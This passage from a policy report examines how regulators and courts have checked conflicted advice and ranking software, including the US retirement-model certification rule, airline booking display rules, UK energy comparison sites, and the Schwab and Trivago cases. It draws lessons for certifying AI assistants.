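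However, the rule does not require savers to receive the certificate. The notice they must get before any advice covers fees, business relationships and the adviser's fiduciary status, but it need not include the expert's findings.

Even with a certificate, the adviser must be able to show that the model complied. If it did not, the adviser loses the exemption for the affected transactions and may owe excise taxes. An adviser with a pattern of violations loses the exemption for all advice given over the period. The Department of Labor considered these taxes one of the most significant deterrents in the scheme. They give an adviser some reason to want a careful certifier, a reason that sellers in the previous section's rating models lack.

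The law also makes anyone who develops or markets the model a fiduciary by default, along with the firm that gives the advice. One of them can elect to be the only one treated as a fiduciary for developing or marketing the model, but this doesn't release a firm that actually gives advice from its duties. If the same law covered AI assistants, a model's developer would share responsibility for advice in the savings app unless another firm formally took it on.

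### The annual audit

Because the model is certified before anyone uses it, the rule also requires an independent audit, at least once a year, of the advice that savers actually received. The auditor must meet the same 10% test and must not have helped develop the advice service. The firm that certified the model cannot be the auditor, because the audit includes checking whether the certifier was eligible.

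The auditor may examine a sample and chooses its size. The Department expects the auditor to look for patterns in the failures and to expand the sample where failures cluster. It rejected the idea that an auditor could check only whether a firm had followed its own procedures. If an auditor found no violations in 300 randomly chosen recommendations, the violation rate could still be about 1% by the 3/*n* rule.

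In a workplace plan, the auditor reports to the adviser and to the employer or other fiduciary that authorised the service. One commenter suggested telling savers the results too, but the Department did not adopt this. IRA owners have no employer to read the report, so the adviser must send it to them or post it online. If the report finds noncompliance, the adviser must also send it to the Department within 30 days. Firms asked to report only "material" violations, or to have time to correct violations before reporting them. The Department refused both because it wanted to judge for itself how serious a violation was.

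### What the rule left open

The rule does not define a generally accepted investment theory. One commenter warned that certifiers would struggle without a definition and proposed that a panel of experts publish a list. Most of those who addressed the question opposed fixing the theories in law, because investment research keeps changing. They disagreed about how many years of past returns models should use, with some wanting at least 5 and others 10 or 20. This choice can greatly affect the recommendations. The Department found no consensus beyond modern portfolio theory, which spreads money across assets to get the best expected return for a given level of risk.

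Two honest certifiers could disagree about the same model, which would make it easier for an adviser to shop for one who will approve it. This problem would be worse for an assistant that answers questions about insurance, health and holidays, because those subjects have no counterpart to modern portfolio theory.

The Department also set no credentials for certifiers. It had asked for suggestions in 2006 and 2008, and concluded that it could not specify academic or other qualifications. One commenter recommended making certifiers fiduciaries, but the Department did not do so because it considered this too large a change to adopt without further consultation. Certification alone therefore creates no fiduciary duty under ERISA towards the savers who rely on the model.

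The adviser chooses both the certifier and the auditor. The rule treats each choice as a fiduciary act, so the adviser must choose prudently, but nobody has to approve the choice. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the certifier and the auditor would each receive a 2 for independence, because the company they assess hires and pays them.

### DALBAR's warnings

The weaknesses of this design were foreseeable. In January 2007, the Department's pension branch received DALBAR's *Comments to EBSA on Computer Model Certification* (2007). DALBAR rates financial companies and certifies financial advisers, and its co-signatory, Zacks IFE, sold audits of computer-generated advice programmes. Both firms sold services close to those the new law would require, and some of their proposals, such as yearly recertification, would have created more of this work. That is a reason for caution about their remedies,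 but anyone can check their warnings against the text of the rule.

DALBAR wrote in its letter that the hardest cases in its thirty years of evaluating financial firms were those that failed. A model's failure disrupts the adviser's business, so the adviser disputes the result and looks for an evaluator with lower standards. DALBAR called this "shopping" for an expert, behaviour that Bolton and colleagues modelled among companies seeking credit ratings. The ban on financial ties does not prevent it, because a lenient expert can still be independent.

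DALBAR proposed giving the adviser a period, such as 180 days, to correct the faults while the model remained in use. During that time, no other expert could certify it. This would prevent the adviser from quickly switching experts after a failure, but the adviser could still start with the expert it expected to be most lenient, and savers would get advice from a failing model for up to six months. The 2011 rule includes no such period and doesn't require a certificate to mention that another expert has refused one.

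DALBAR also warned that the settings in each plan's implementation, which the software's developer does not control, can bias a sound model. The adviser can alter them to favour certain investments. If one fund's historical data is incomplete, for instance, the model may recommend it more or less often than it should. According to DALBAR, the wording of questions also matters, because savers asked "What risks are you willing to take" will lean against risk more than savers asked "Are you comfortable with market fluctuations". An adviser that earned more from shares than from bonds could prefer the second wording.

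A system prompt plays much the same role in an AI assistant. Two apps can run the same model with different system prompts and give different recommendations. DALBAR wanted the expert to certify the range of settings that any implementation could use, which is feasible for interest-rate data and a fixed questionnaire. But a system prompt can contain any text, so a certifier could not test the full range and would have to certify particular prompts. In the experiment by So and Imas, the model's advice changed because of two sentences about whom it reported to, which suggests that small edits would matter.

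DALBAR's third warning was that telephone staff could alter or invent the answers they entered into a model or the results they read back to savers. Few savers used advice software on their own. In DALBAR's surveys since 1998, the share who acted on a model's results ranged from 5% to below 1%. Some providers raised usage by having staff ask the questions, enter the answers and read out the results over the phone. DALBAR wanted certifiers to check a random selection of these calls.

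A language model that explains the rankings of a provably neutral program, as in the previous section's design, would have the same role as the telephone staff. It would collect the user's answers and report the result, and it could distort either. Certifying only the ranking program would leave the gap that DALBAR described, although a certifier could sample written conversations much more cheaply than telephone calls.

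The final rule addresses some of this. The model has to be "designed and operated" to meet the requirements, so biased settings would break the rule, and the annual audit covers the advice savers received. But the rule does not specifically require the certifier to examine settings, question wording or delivery.

DALBAR also proposed tests that a certifier of AI assistants could adapt. The expert would search the past year's recommendations for cases where the model picked an option that paid the adviser more, although the plan offered others with comparable or better returns for their risk. The expert would also identify the options that made up half of all selections, check whether their popularity had a reasonable basis, and compare the results with those of other models built on similar theories. Unlike a paired test, these comparisons could reveal a bias that the designer had built into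 the criteria. Because they need records of real recommendations, they cannot support a certificate issued before first use.

DALBAR wanted the software to get a new certificate every year, and also after any change likely to affect about 5% of savers or any credible evidence that a model had failed. It expected software updates and changes to plan menus several times a year. The 2011 rule requires a new certificate only after relevant modifications, and leaves the yearly check to the auditor.

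### How much firms used the exemption

The Labor Department estimated that retirement savers lost more than $114 billion in 2010 through mistakes such as poor diversification and badly timed trades. It expected advice under the 2006 Act and the rule to prevent $7 billion to $18 billion of these losses a year, at a cost of $2 billion to $5 billion. Its main estimate assumed that savers who received advice would make half as many errors, and that the safeguards would work, so that none of the permitted arrangements would give very bad advice.

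It is much harder to establish what happened afterwards. In 2011, the Department of Labor based its paperwork estimates on 16,000 advisory firms. In a later filing to renew its approval to collect the information, *Statutory Exemption for the Provision of Investment Advice to Participants and Beneficiaries*, the Department used a figure of 8,938. The fall is not evidence of a change in demand, because both figures are assumptions about how many firms will use the exemption, and both include firms that choose fee levelling.

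Firms do not have to file their certificates with the government. The only documents they must submit without a request are audit reports that find noncompliance involving IRAs. The Department of Labor therefore cannot tell from routine filings how many models experts have certified, or whether an expert has ever refused. There is no documented refusal, and an adviser refused by one expert could go to another without leaving a public record.

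Some weak evidence suggests that firms made limited use of the exemption. When the Department invited comments in August 2023 on renewing the paperwork requirements, it received none, which is surprising if nearly 9,000 firms were paying for yearly audits. Firms could also use the SunAmerica approach, which requires neither a certificate nor the exemption's annual audit. Under that approach, a fund company could hire an independent firm to design and control the advice instead of building a model and paying two other firms to check it.

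This precedent shows that lawmakers can write a fairly detailed certification scheme for conflicted advice software. Nobody appears to have tested whether certified models gave less biased advice than uncertified ones.

### The SEC's proposal on predictive data analytics

In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, voted three to two to propose rules that would have covered conflicts of interest in almost any software these firms use with investors.

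The proposal defined a "covered technology" as an algorithm, model or similar process that optimises for, predicts, guides, forecasts or directs investors' investment-related behaviour or outcomes. The rules would have applied whenever a firm used one in an "investor interaction", such as giving information, soliciting business or managing an account. They would have covered both a chatbot's answers and screen designs that encourage people to trade. Purely administrative uses would have been exempt.

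A conflict of interest existed whenever the technology took into account an interest of the firm or its staff. The firm would then have gone through the following steps:

1. Evaluate each technology for conflicts, with tests before first use, before any material change and periodically afterwards.
2. Determine whether a conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's.
3. If so, promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

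Suppose a brokerage app ranks funds with a model that includes the firm's revenue from each fund among its inputs. That input is a conflict, even if the ranking is good. If tests showed that it moved funds that paid the firm more above funds that were better for the investor, the firm could remove the input, or keep it and adjust the model so that the investor's interest always came first. Telling investors about the conflict would not have been enough.

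The SEC also took the view that a firm would still have had to identify conflicts if it couldn't explain how a model reached its results. Firms might have had to add ways to explain the model's output, or stop using it with investors. Identifying conflicts could have been the hardest requirement to meet for a large language model, since training can produce a preference that does not appear as an identifiable input.

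The firm would have made all these judgments itself. It would have had to adopt written policies, review them every year and keep records that SEC examiners could inspect, but it would not have needed an outside certifier or auditor. The proposal therefore required firms to do more about a conflict than the 2011 rule did, but it was more lenient about who checked. A firm that set its own tests, ran them and interpreted the results would score 0 for independence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, unless an examiner repeated the work.

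Trade associations, including the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association and the Investment Company Institute, opposed the proposal. They argued that its definitions were broad enough to cover spreadsheets, retirement calculators and ordinary statistical tools. Almost any tool a company builds reflects the company's interests to some degree, so firms would have had to test and document nearly every tool. Critics also pointed out that securities law already imposed duties about conflicts of interest and had long accepted disclosure and consent as a remedy for many of them. Some firms might have withdrawn useful tools to avoid the cost. The two dissenting commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, raised similar objections.

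Supporters, including the advocacy group Better Markets, replied that software can steer many investors at once and adapt to each one's habits. The SEC argued that disclosure works poorly when a conflict is complex and may change with every update. The existing rule for brokers applies to recommendations, but a design feature can influence trading without recommending anything in particular. The proposal would not have banned any technology, since a firm could have kept a tool once it had dealt with the harmful conflict.

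The critics had a good case that the definitions were too broad. A calculator that applies a published formula hardly needs the same testing as a system that learns which messages make people trade. But a definition limited to advanced AI would have let a firm move the same bias into a simpler program. The experiments by Cain and colleagues support the SEC's doubts about disclosure, although they tested people giving advice on the value of coins in a jar. A rule limited to software that ranks, recommends or prompts transactions might have met much of the criticism.

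On 12 June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others, and stated that it did not intend to issue final rules on them. Any future rule in the area would need a new proposal. No firm ever had to carry out the tests, so it is unclear whether firms could have done so.

### What governs automated investment advice now

Automated investment advisers, often called robo-advisers, are subject to the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which makes them fiduciaries. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation of that duty, an adviser must eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. An adviser can therefore lawfully keep many conflicts. In 2017, the SEC's staff recommended that robo-advisers explain the assumptions and limits of their algorithms, make sure their questionnaires gather enough information, and test their software. Neither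 the fiduciary duty nor the staff guidance requires an independent certificate.

Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers' recommendations to ordinary customers to be in the customer's best interest. Brokers must also disclose material conflicts, mitigate those that give individual staff a reason to favour the firm, and eliminate certain sales contests. The SEC can bring cases when automated advice breaks existing law, as it did in 2022 over the cash held in Charles Schwab's automated portfolios.

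For retirement savings, the 2006 exemption and the 2011 rule still apply. So does a broader exemption for fiduciaries who receive conflicted pay, the Department of Labor's *Prohibited Transaction Exemption 2020-02, Improving Investment Advice for Workers & Retirees*, which took effect in February 2021. It originally did not cover advice that a website generates without any involvement from a human professional. The Department's *Proposed Amendment to Prohibited Transaction Exemption 2020-02* (2023) would have extended it to such advice. The Department finished amending the exemption in 2024, when it also widened the definition of a fiduciary.

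A court vacated the 2024 rule, and the 2020 rules apply again from 20 April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Labor Dept. Ensures Fair Play in Group Retirement Exemptions*, a summary of federal notices. If this restores the original exclusion, fully automated advisers whose pay creates a conflict of interest cannot use the broader exemption. They would have to level their fees, have their model certified, or hand control of the advice to an independent expert, as SunAmerica did. The certified-model option may therefore matter more now than when the 2024 rule seemed likely to survive.

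Almost none of these rules cover the savings app from the first section. An ordinary insured bank deposit is not a security, so the SEC's rules for advisers and brokers do not apply to advice about it. ERISA and the tax code's ban would apply only if the user held the $20,000 in a retirement plan or an IRA.

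## Neutral-ranking rules for airline booking systems and energy comparison sites

The 2011 retirement rule left certifiers to decide when a model "inappropriately" favoured the adviser's own products. Regulators of airline booking systems and British energy comparison sites tried to leave less to judgment by writing rules for how options were ranked.

### How airlines ranked their own flights first

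From the mid-1970s, American, United and other large airlines put terminals in travel agents' offices. The terminals showed flight times, fares and available seats, and agents could use them to book flights and print tickets. These computer reservation systems listed rival airlines too, because no airline flew everywhere and few agents had more than one system. According to *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, 43% of US travel agencies (weighted by revenue) used American's system, Sabre, and 27% used United's, Apollo.

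The court used a hypothetical to explain how an owner could bias its system. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at around noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute "penalty" to rivals' flights, so it ranks Frontier's as if it left at 12:30, behind United's. The true times still appear, and an alert agent would not be fooled. But the screen had room for only eight flights, and penalties like this could push a better flight onto a second screen that the agent never opened. An assistant that names only one bank has a similar effect, because it shows the user no alternatives.

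The court thought the advantage looked small but apparently brought the owners millions of dollars in extra passenger revenue. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a 1983 analysis done for United. The analysis concluded that installing Apollo at an agency, instead of another airline's system, would raise United's revenue by 13%. United later objected that this figure combined extra sales with sales it had only avoided losing to a rival's system, and cut the estimate roughly in half.

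Even the lower figure does not isolate the effect of the ranking. Apollo also gave agents better data on United's last free seats, and agents may simply have favoured the airline whose system they used, which the GAO called a "halo effect". GAO (1988) told Congress that each system's market share also depended on where its owner had hubs, so anyone simply comparing agencies could mistake the effect of a strong local airline for that of a biased screen.

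### What the 1984 rules left open

Civil Aeronautics Board rules that took effect in November 1984 barred booking systems from using an airline's identity to select or order flights. The Board, which then regulated US airlines, didn't prescribe an order, so each system could still choose its own ranking criteria.

Nobody knew how much of the owners' advantage remained after the rules took effect. Consultants working for rival airlines assumed that the rules removed half of it, while United assumed that they removed all of it. The GAO called both assumptions arbitrary and recommended studying how individual travel agents with different systems booked under the rules.

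The owners found two ways around the rules. First, the ban covered only a system's main display, so some airlines offered biased secondary displays. The *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole on Computerized Reservation Systems* (March 1985) announced that United, American and TWA, which had over 80% of the market, would remove deliberate bias from their integrated displays. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, banned biased secondary displays in 1992.

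Owners could also choose ranking criteria that did not refer to any airline but favoured their own flights. The US Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) describes this practice in Apollo, whose main US owners were United and US Airways. Apollo relied heavily on "displacement time", the gap between a traveller's requested departure time and the flight's actual one. This favoured airlines with many connecting flights through a hub, including Apollo's owners, over airlines such as Alaska that flew one-stop routes on a single plane. Alaska estimated that it could lose $15 million a year. The Department questioned the display in 1994, but Apollo's operator still had not fixed it by 1997.

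Other criteria had the same problem. Sabre and Apollo also favoured connections on a single airline. Travellers usually prefer these, but favouring them could hide better flights. Reno Air gave the example of a traveller leaving Newark for Reno after 12:30 p.m., who would find 17 such connections listed above one that combined American and Reno Air flights. The combined trip arrived earlier than all 17, and more than four hours earlier than nine of them.

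Ranking nonstop flights by total journey time encouraged airlines to submit unrealistic schedules, and the systems agreed to stop ranking them that way. American had also asked for rival systems to give journey time less weight, and its internal documents showed that this factor tended to lower its own flights in the rankings.

In 1997, the Department adopted two narrow rules. Every system had to offer at least one display that did not favour single-airline connections. Each integrated display also had to either make significant use of journey time when selecting flights or rank single-plane flights above connections. The Department put off a third, broader proposal that display criteria be "rationally related to consumer preferences". This was the closest the rules came to requiring loyalty to the traveller. Several parties called it too vague to be useful, including Midwest Express, one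 of the airlines whose complaints had led to the proposals.

Travel agents could still give biased advice even when the booking system's display was neutral. Airlines paid travel agents bonus commissions, known as overrides, for sending them more business. The *Report on Travel Agent Commission Overrides* found that these payments could turn a neutral agent into a distributor for one airline without passengers knowing, and that agencies could buy software to rearrange the systems' displays. The federal display rules did not cover agencies' own displays.

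### The European code and its auditors

The European Community went further and prescribed the order. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2299/89* (1989), as amended in 1993 and 1999, required the main display to list flights as follows, unless the traveller asked for something else:

1. Nonstop flights, by departure time.
2. Other direct flights without a change of aircraft, by journey time.
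3. Connecting flights, by journey time.

Because repeated entries would push rivals off the screen, the code also barred any flight from appearing more than once, with an exception for flights that airlines sold jointly. Where practicable, the display had to include connections through at least nine airports. Travel agents had to use the neutral display unless the traveller's preferences called for another, and travellers could demand a printout of what the agent saw.

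The 1993 amendment added a yearly check by an independent auditor, who could inspect the system's programs and procedures at any time. The company that ran the system chose the auditor but had to notify the listed airlines three months before each appointment. Any of them could object that the auditor was not capable of the work, and the European Commission would then decide whether to replace the auditor. A similar right to object would be useful for a loyalty certificate, because Bank A has a strong reason to object to a weak certifier of an app that earns commission from Bank B.

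The required audit covered equal access to a system's facilities and the handling of booking data, but not the ranking. The regulation doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that rivals could see the ranking for themselves and had more trouble seeing how the system worked internally. The GAO had noted that an owner's flights could be easier and more reliable to book because the booking system shared hardware and software with the owner's internal system, and that such differences were hard to observe.

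The companies that ran the booking systems had to submit their auditors' reports to the Commission, but the code did not require anyone to publish them. The detailed public findings on Apollo's ranking came instead from the US government, after airlines that were losing bookings complained to it. Such complaints work less well as a check on AI assistants, because a bank cannot see the private conversations in which an app recommends its competitor, whereas an airline could ask for the same display that travel agents saw.

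### Why the United States dropped its rules

By 2004, US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, and about a quarter of airline tickets were sold online. The US Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) therefore let most of the rules expire that January. The ban on biased displays lasted until 31 July.

The Department still thought bias was a danger. It expected systems without airline owners to sell favourable positions to airlines, and reasoned that they would want to do so only if airlines thought bias worked. It also doubted that travellers would punish an agent for using a biased system, because someone who later heard of a better flight would probably assume it had been sold out. The Department nevertheless let the ban lapse because it expected the internet to make other sources easy to check, and it kept its general power to act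 against unfair or deceptive practices.

The US Department of Justice's advice assumed that airlines would stay out of owning the booking systems. But when the airlines sold the systems, they removed only one source of the conflict of interest. A system that no airline owns can still earn more by ranking one airline first, much as the savings app can without belonging to Bank B.

Europe revised its code instead of abandoning it. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct for computerised reservation systems* (2007) proposed a replacement on the grounds that new booking channels had overtaken rules from a time when airlines owned most of the systems. The new code, Regulation 80/2009, has applied since 29 March 2009. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2009/80*, the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its previous year's turnover for breaking the code.

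### Ofgem's Confidence Code

British energy comparison sites rank gas and electricity tariffs, and many earn a commission when a customer switches. Ofgem, the energy regulator, runs a voluntary accreditation scheme for them called the Confidence Code, which it took over from the consumer body Consumer Focus in 2013. According to a MoneySuperMarket announcement on the investor website London South East, accredited sites had to be independent of energy suppliers, follow rules on how they ranked and displayed results, and undergo an independent audit.

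Those audits could not prevent the best-known abuse, because the code allowed it. As lovemoney's *Ofgem sets new standards for energy comparison websites* explains, the older version of the code let sites take users to a partial list of tariffs from suppliers that paid commission. Even if the ranking within that list was correct, a shopper who did not change the settings would never see a cheaper tariff from a supplier that paid no commission.

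In January 2015, Ofgem announced that accredited sites would have to show every available tariff unless the shopper actively chose to see fewer. They would also have to prominently list the suppliers that paid them, according to WiredGov's *Ofgem strengthens Confidence Code for price comparison websites* (2015). Two weeks later, a committee of MPs questioned senior executives of five large sites: MoneySuperMarket, uSwitch, Compare the Market, Confused and Go Compare.

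The industry defended itself publicly in part by saying that it supported reform. Uswitch (2015) said that it had helped Ofgem shape the new code and had long wanted all comparison sites to comply with one. The consumer site MoneySavingExpert (2015), which ran an energy comparison service, told its readers that even flawed comparison sites served people better than energy suppliers did, since a supplier might at best move a customer to its own cheapest tariff. That is a good reason to use a comparison site, but it doesn't show that the site is impartial.

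The Energy and Climate Change Committee was not persuaded, and concluded that some sites had used misleading language and default settings to show only deals that earned them commission of up to £30 (The Independent, *Price comparison sites should pay fines if they 'dupe' customers, MPs say*). The committee's *Price comparison sites should pay compensation to misled energy consumers* (2015) demanded compensation for customers whom sites had misled into switching to deals that were not the cheapest. The MPs also blamed the voluntary code. Utility Week's *MPs attack Ofgem's hands off approach to switching sites* reports that they found few consumers knew about the code, and that they wanted either licences for the sites or a rule that suppliers could use only accredited ones.

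Ofgem's *Confidence Code* (2015) put the new requirements into effect that March, but the rule that sites must show every tariff did not last. The Competition and Markets Authority recommended removing it. One argument for removal is that a supplier has little reason to pay a site commission, or offer it an exclusive discount, if the site must list the supplier's tariffs anyway. UK Parliament's *Changes to price comparison websites will undermine trust and competition* records MPs' objection that shoppers expect a comparison site to cover the whole market.

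Ofgem sided with the competition authority and ended the Whole of Market requirement in July 2018, according to its *Decision on implementing the CMA’s recommendation to remove the Whole of Market* (2018). Since then, accredited sites have been free to show only deals that pay them, according to Energy Live News' *Ofgem removes requirement for PCWs to show ‘wide range’ of energy tariffs*. The accreditation kept its name but lost the promise that mattered most in 2015, so it could easily mislead shoppers who remembered that promise.

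### Where a checker can recompute the order

Both schemes had gaps, but they had an advantage over the retirement rule, because once someone has specified the correct order, a checker with the same data can work it out again and compare it with the ranking shown.

Suppose tariff A costs 25p per unit of electricity plus 50p a day, and tariff B costs 24p per unit plus 60p a day. A household that uses 3,000 units a year would pay £932.50 on A and £939 on B, so a site that ranks by price must put A first. A single result with B first proves a fault. A paired test, by contrast, needs many thousands of runs to detect a small shift.

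The checker does need the site's inputs. B is cheaper above 3,650 units a year, so a site could favour B by assuming that households use more electricity than they do. The checker also needs the full list of tariffs, or it will miss the kind of omission that the older Confidence Code allowed. A correct calculation shows only that the site followed its rule, so Apollo's ranking by displacement time could have passed such a check every day and still cost Alaska millions.

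Some requests to an AI assistant meet these conditions. For example, if a user wants the highest rate on an insured one-year deposit of $20,000, a certifier can require the assistant to save the list of accounts it considered, and the certifier can then recompute the ranking. The certifier would also have to check that the assistant's explanation matches the ranking.

Most requests are less precise, such as "somewhere safe where I can get at the money if I need it". The assistant then has to decide how much interest is worth giving up for easy withdrawals, and it can make that choice in Bank B's favour, just as Apollo's owners chose displacement time. No regulator could specify the right trade-off in advance, because it depends on the user. The assistant could state its criteria and ask the user to confirm them before ranking anything, so that the checker could recompute the ranking. But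 users may accept whatever criteria the assistant suggests.

A checker can still catch some bad advice even when people disagree about the trade-off. Apollo sometimes listed connecting flights from Seattle to Burbank above an Alaska Airlines flight that left up to an hour later and landed sooner. At the same fare, almost nobody would prefer the connecting flight, however they weigh departure time against journey time. Likewise, if Bank A pays more interest than Bank B and is at least as good in every other way, recommending Bank B to any user who wants a savings account is a mistake.

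This test becomes less useful as more criteria matter. If two options differ at random on each of *k* independent criteria, the chance that one of them is better on every criterion is:

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

If two options are equally likely to be better on each criterion, independently of the other criteria, the chance that one is better on all of them is 50% for two criteria but only about 0.2% for ten. Retirement advice may involve ten or more, including fees, taxes, health, other savings and how the user would react to a loss. A checker could verify the figures an assistant quotes and catch a fund that is identical to another but charges more. It could rarely prove that the assistant should have recommended a different plan.

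## Court and enforcement cases in which software favoured the payer

Regulators and courts can order a company to hand over documents, data and code that an outside checker never sees. Such evidence showed that software from Schwab, Trivago and Practice Fusion favoured the company itself or a sponsor that paid it. In a related case, eClinicalWorks allegedly got medical software certified by preparing it for the exact items in the test.

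### Cash in Schwab's automated portfolios

Charles Schwab, a US brokerage, offered an automated adviser called Schwab Intelligent Portfolios that charged no advisory fee. It spread each client's money across investments and kept part of it in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, which lent it out at a higher interest rate than it paid clients and kept the difference. Schwab therefore earned more when clients held more cash.

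InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022) reports, citing the regulator's order, that the portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of clients' assets in cash. A $20,000 portfolio would therefore hold $1,200 to $5,880 in cash. If the bank earned two percentage points more on its loans than it paid clients, it would make $24 to $118 a year from an account that appeared to be free.

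According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients from March 2015 to November 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their robo-adviser portfolios. Schwab's own analyses showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would make clients less money for the same amount of risk. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, said that Schwab actually set the amount based on how much money it wanted to make.

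Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in repaid gains and interest, $187 million in total, without admitting or denying the findings. Schwab defended holding cash as an alternative to charging a fee, according to Retirement Income Journal's *Robo advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*. The defence has some force, since clients who pay no fee have to pay in some other way, and a 0.25% fee on $20,000 would cost $50 a year. But clients couldn't compare the two options without knowing what the cash cost them.

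Clients could see how much cash they held, but not why. Caution is a legitimate reason to hold cash, so an outside tester who found a 15% cash share would have had grounds for suspicion but no proof. A paired test would not have helped, because there was no version of the product without Schwab's interest in it to compare against.

The SEC could inspect Schwab's records, and its examiners and economists contributed to the investigation. Clients who sued on their own did worse. A court dismissed their class action a week before the SEC settlement, InvestmentNews reports.

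Schwab had already found the problem in its own analyses, but it kept the cash in place for years. This is a reason to doubt self-assessment unless an outsider can also read the results. The SEC's 2023 proposal, since withdrawn, would have relied on self-assessment. The settlement required an independent consultant to review Schwab's policies on disclosure, advertising and marketing, but not to decide how much cash was good for clients.

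### How Trivago chose its top offer

Trivago's website compares the prices that booking sites such as Expedia charge for a hotel room. For each hotel, it displayed one offer in large green type, which this section calls the top offer. Each booking site bid a fee that it would pay Trivago for every click on its offer. Trivago's algorithm scored each offer, mainly on its price and this fee, and made the highest-scoring one the top offer. If a booking site bid less than a confidential minimum, its offer did not appear.

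In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia found that Trivago had misled users by presenting the top offer as the cheapest or otherwise the most attractive. Its television advertisements had promised "the ideal hotel for the best price". Expert witnesses for both sides agreed that 66.8% of listings had a cheaper offer than the top one. When the top offer was not the cheapest, it carried a higher fee than the cheapest one 95.9% of the time.

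The price differences were usually small. The top offer was the cheapest or within 1% of the cheapest in 63.1% of listings, but in about 11% of listings it cost over 10% more.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which brought the case, could legally compel Trivago to answer questions. Trivago's answers showed that, over about 13 months, users clicked on a top offer in 20 million sessions and on an offer behind the "More Deals" button, where the cheaper prices often were, in only 1.4 million.

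From October 2018, Trivago explained on a linked page that its ranking took booking sites' payments into account, and from April 2019 its search results carried the words "How payments to us affect ranking". The court still found that the display misled users until the period covered by the case ended in September 2019.

### Two experts and one algorithm

The ACCC called Victor Bajanov of the analytics firm Quantium as its expert, and Trivago called David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard. They worked from documents that included source code, and from Trivago's data on four cities on three dates. Parkes had the actual weights the algorithm gave each factor, but Bajanov initially had to reconstruct them because he hadn't received them.

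Bajanov and Parkes disagreed about how much the fee mattered. Bajanov trained a separate model to predict which offer the algorithm would choose, and measured how much each factor contributed to the model's predictions. Parkes changed the prices and fees in the data and observed how the algorithm's choice changed.

| | Importance of the fee | Importance of the room price |
|---|---|---|
| Bajanov | 52.9% to 59.2% | 0.7% to 1.0% |
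| Parkes | 33.8% to 44.8% | 45.5% to 60.0% |

Both sets of figures can be right. If ten booking sites all charge $200 for a room and pay Trivago between $1 and $2 a click, the fee decides which offer comes first, and price seems irrelevant in the observed results. But if one of the sites raised its price to $250, it would probably lose the top position even if it paid the highest fee. Parkes compared this to flats in his neighbourhood, where rents are so similar that natural light can seem to matter more than rent.

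The experts agreed that each method was valid for a different question, and the judge did not choose between them. Even on Parkes's figures, the fee was the second most important factor. A certificate stating that "price matters more than payment" would therefore be true by one expert's method and false by the other's. It would be much harder to dispute a certificate stating that no cheaper offer was available for the same room.

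Parkes also suggested that a high bid might indicate a better offer, because booking sites would pay more for clicks that were likely to become bookings. He examined 85 later listings in which the top offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed. He testified that the two offers differed in features such as free cancellation or breakfast in 87% of these listings, and that the statistically significant differences favoured the top offer.

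The judge was not persuaded. The algorithm did not use these features, and neither expert knew how booking sites decided what to bid. Parkes had also not estimated what the extras were worth, and had left out the offers Trivago had filtered out. The owner of the savings app could similarly argue that Bank B can afford a $100 commission because its customers are satisfied and stay. A certifier would need evidence about those customers before accepting that argument.

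The algorithm adjusted each bid using a score that Trivago described as a measure of the quality of the booking site's landing page. Although the experts had code and data, neither could examine how Trivago calculated this score, and Trivago called no employees to testify. The judge refused to assume that the score worked as Trivago said. A certifier could likewise decline to vouch for any component it has only seen described. SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court* warns businesses that a superficial account of an algorithm will not convince a judge.

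### What the ranking cost

Trivago lost its appeal, according to the ACCC's *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. Over the almost three years the case covered, users clicked about 57 million times on top offers that weren't the cheapest. Trivago earned A$53 million to A$58 million more from these clicks than it would have if users had clicked on the cheapest offers, or about A$1 more per click.

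The two sides estimated that users paid about A$37 million more for their rooms than the cheapest offers would have cost, or A$30 million after cancellations. These figures ignore differences in room type and extras. If about 3% of the clicks led to a booking, which was the average among booking sites that shared this data with Trivago, the difference before cancellations was a little over A$20 per booking, which few travellers would have noticed.

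Trivago argued that it had gained only about A$1.7 million, because its Australian profit margin was 3.25%. The judge replied that the extra revenue, or at least much of it, was a benefit, since Trivago spent about three-quarters of its revenue on advertising that attracted more users. The ACCC had asked for a penalty of at least A$90 million. Trivago proposed up to A$15 million, which the judge thought companies would see as an acceptable cost of doing business.

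### Sponsored alerts in Practice Fusion's medical records

Practice Fusion made medical records software for doctors that also displayed alerts suggesting treatments. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, drug companies paid to sponsor some of these alerts. Practice Fusion allegedly let sponsors help choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the conditions that triggered it and, in some cases, write its text.

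Practice Fusion, an electronic health records company, admitted that it had asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Prosecutors did not name the opioid maker, but the details closely match a public research partnership between Practice Fusion and Purdue Pharma, according to BenefitsPRO's *Electronic health records company played a part in pushing opioids* (2020), a Bloomberg story.

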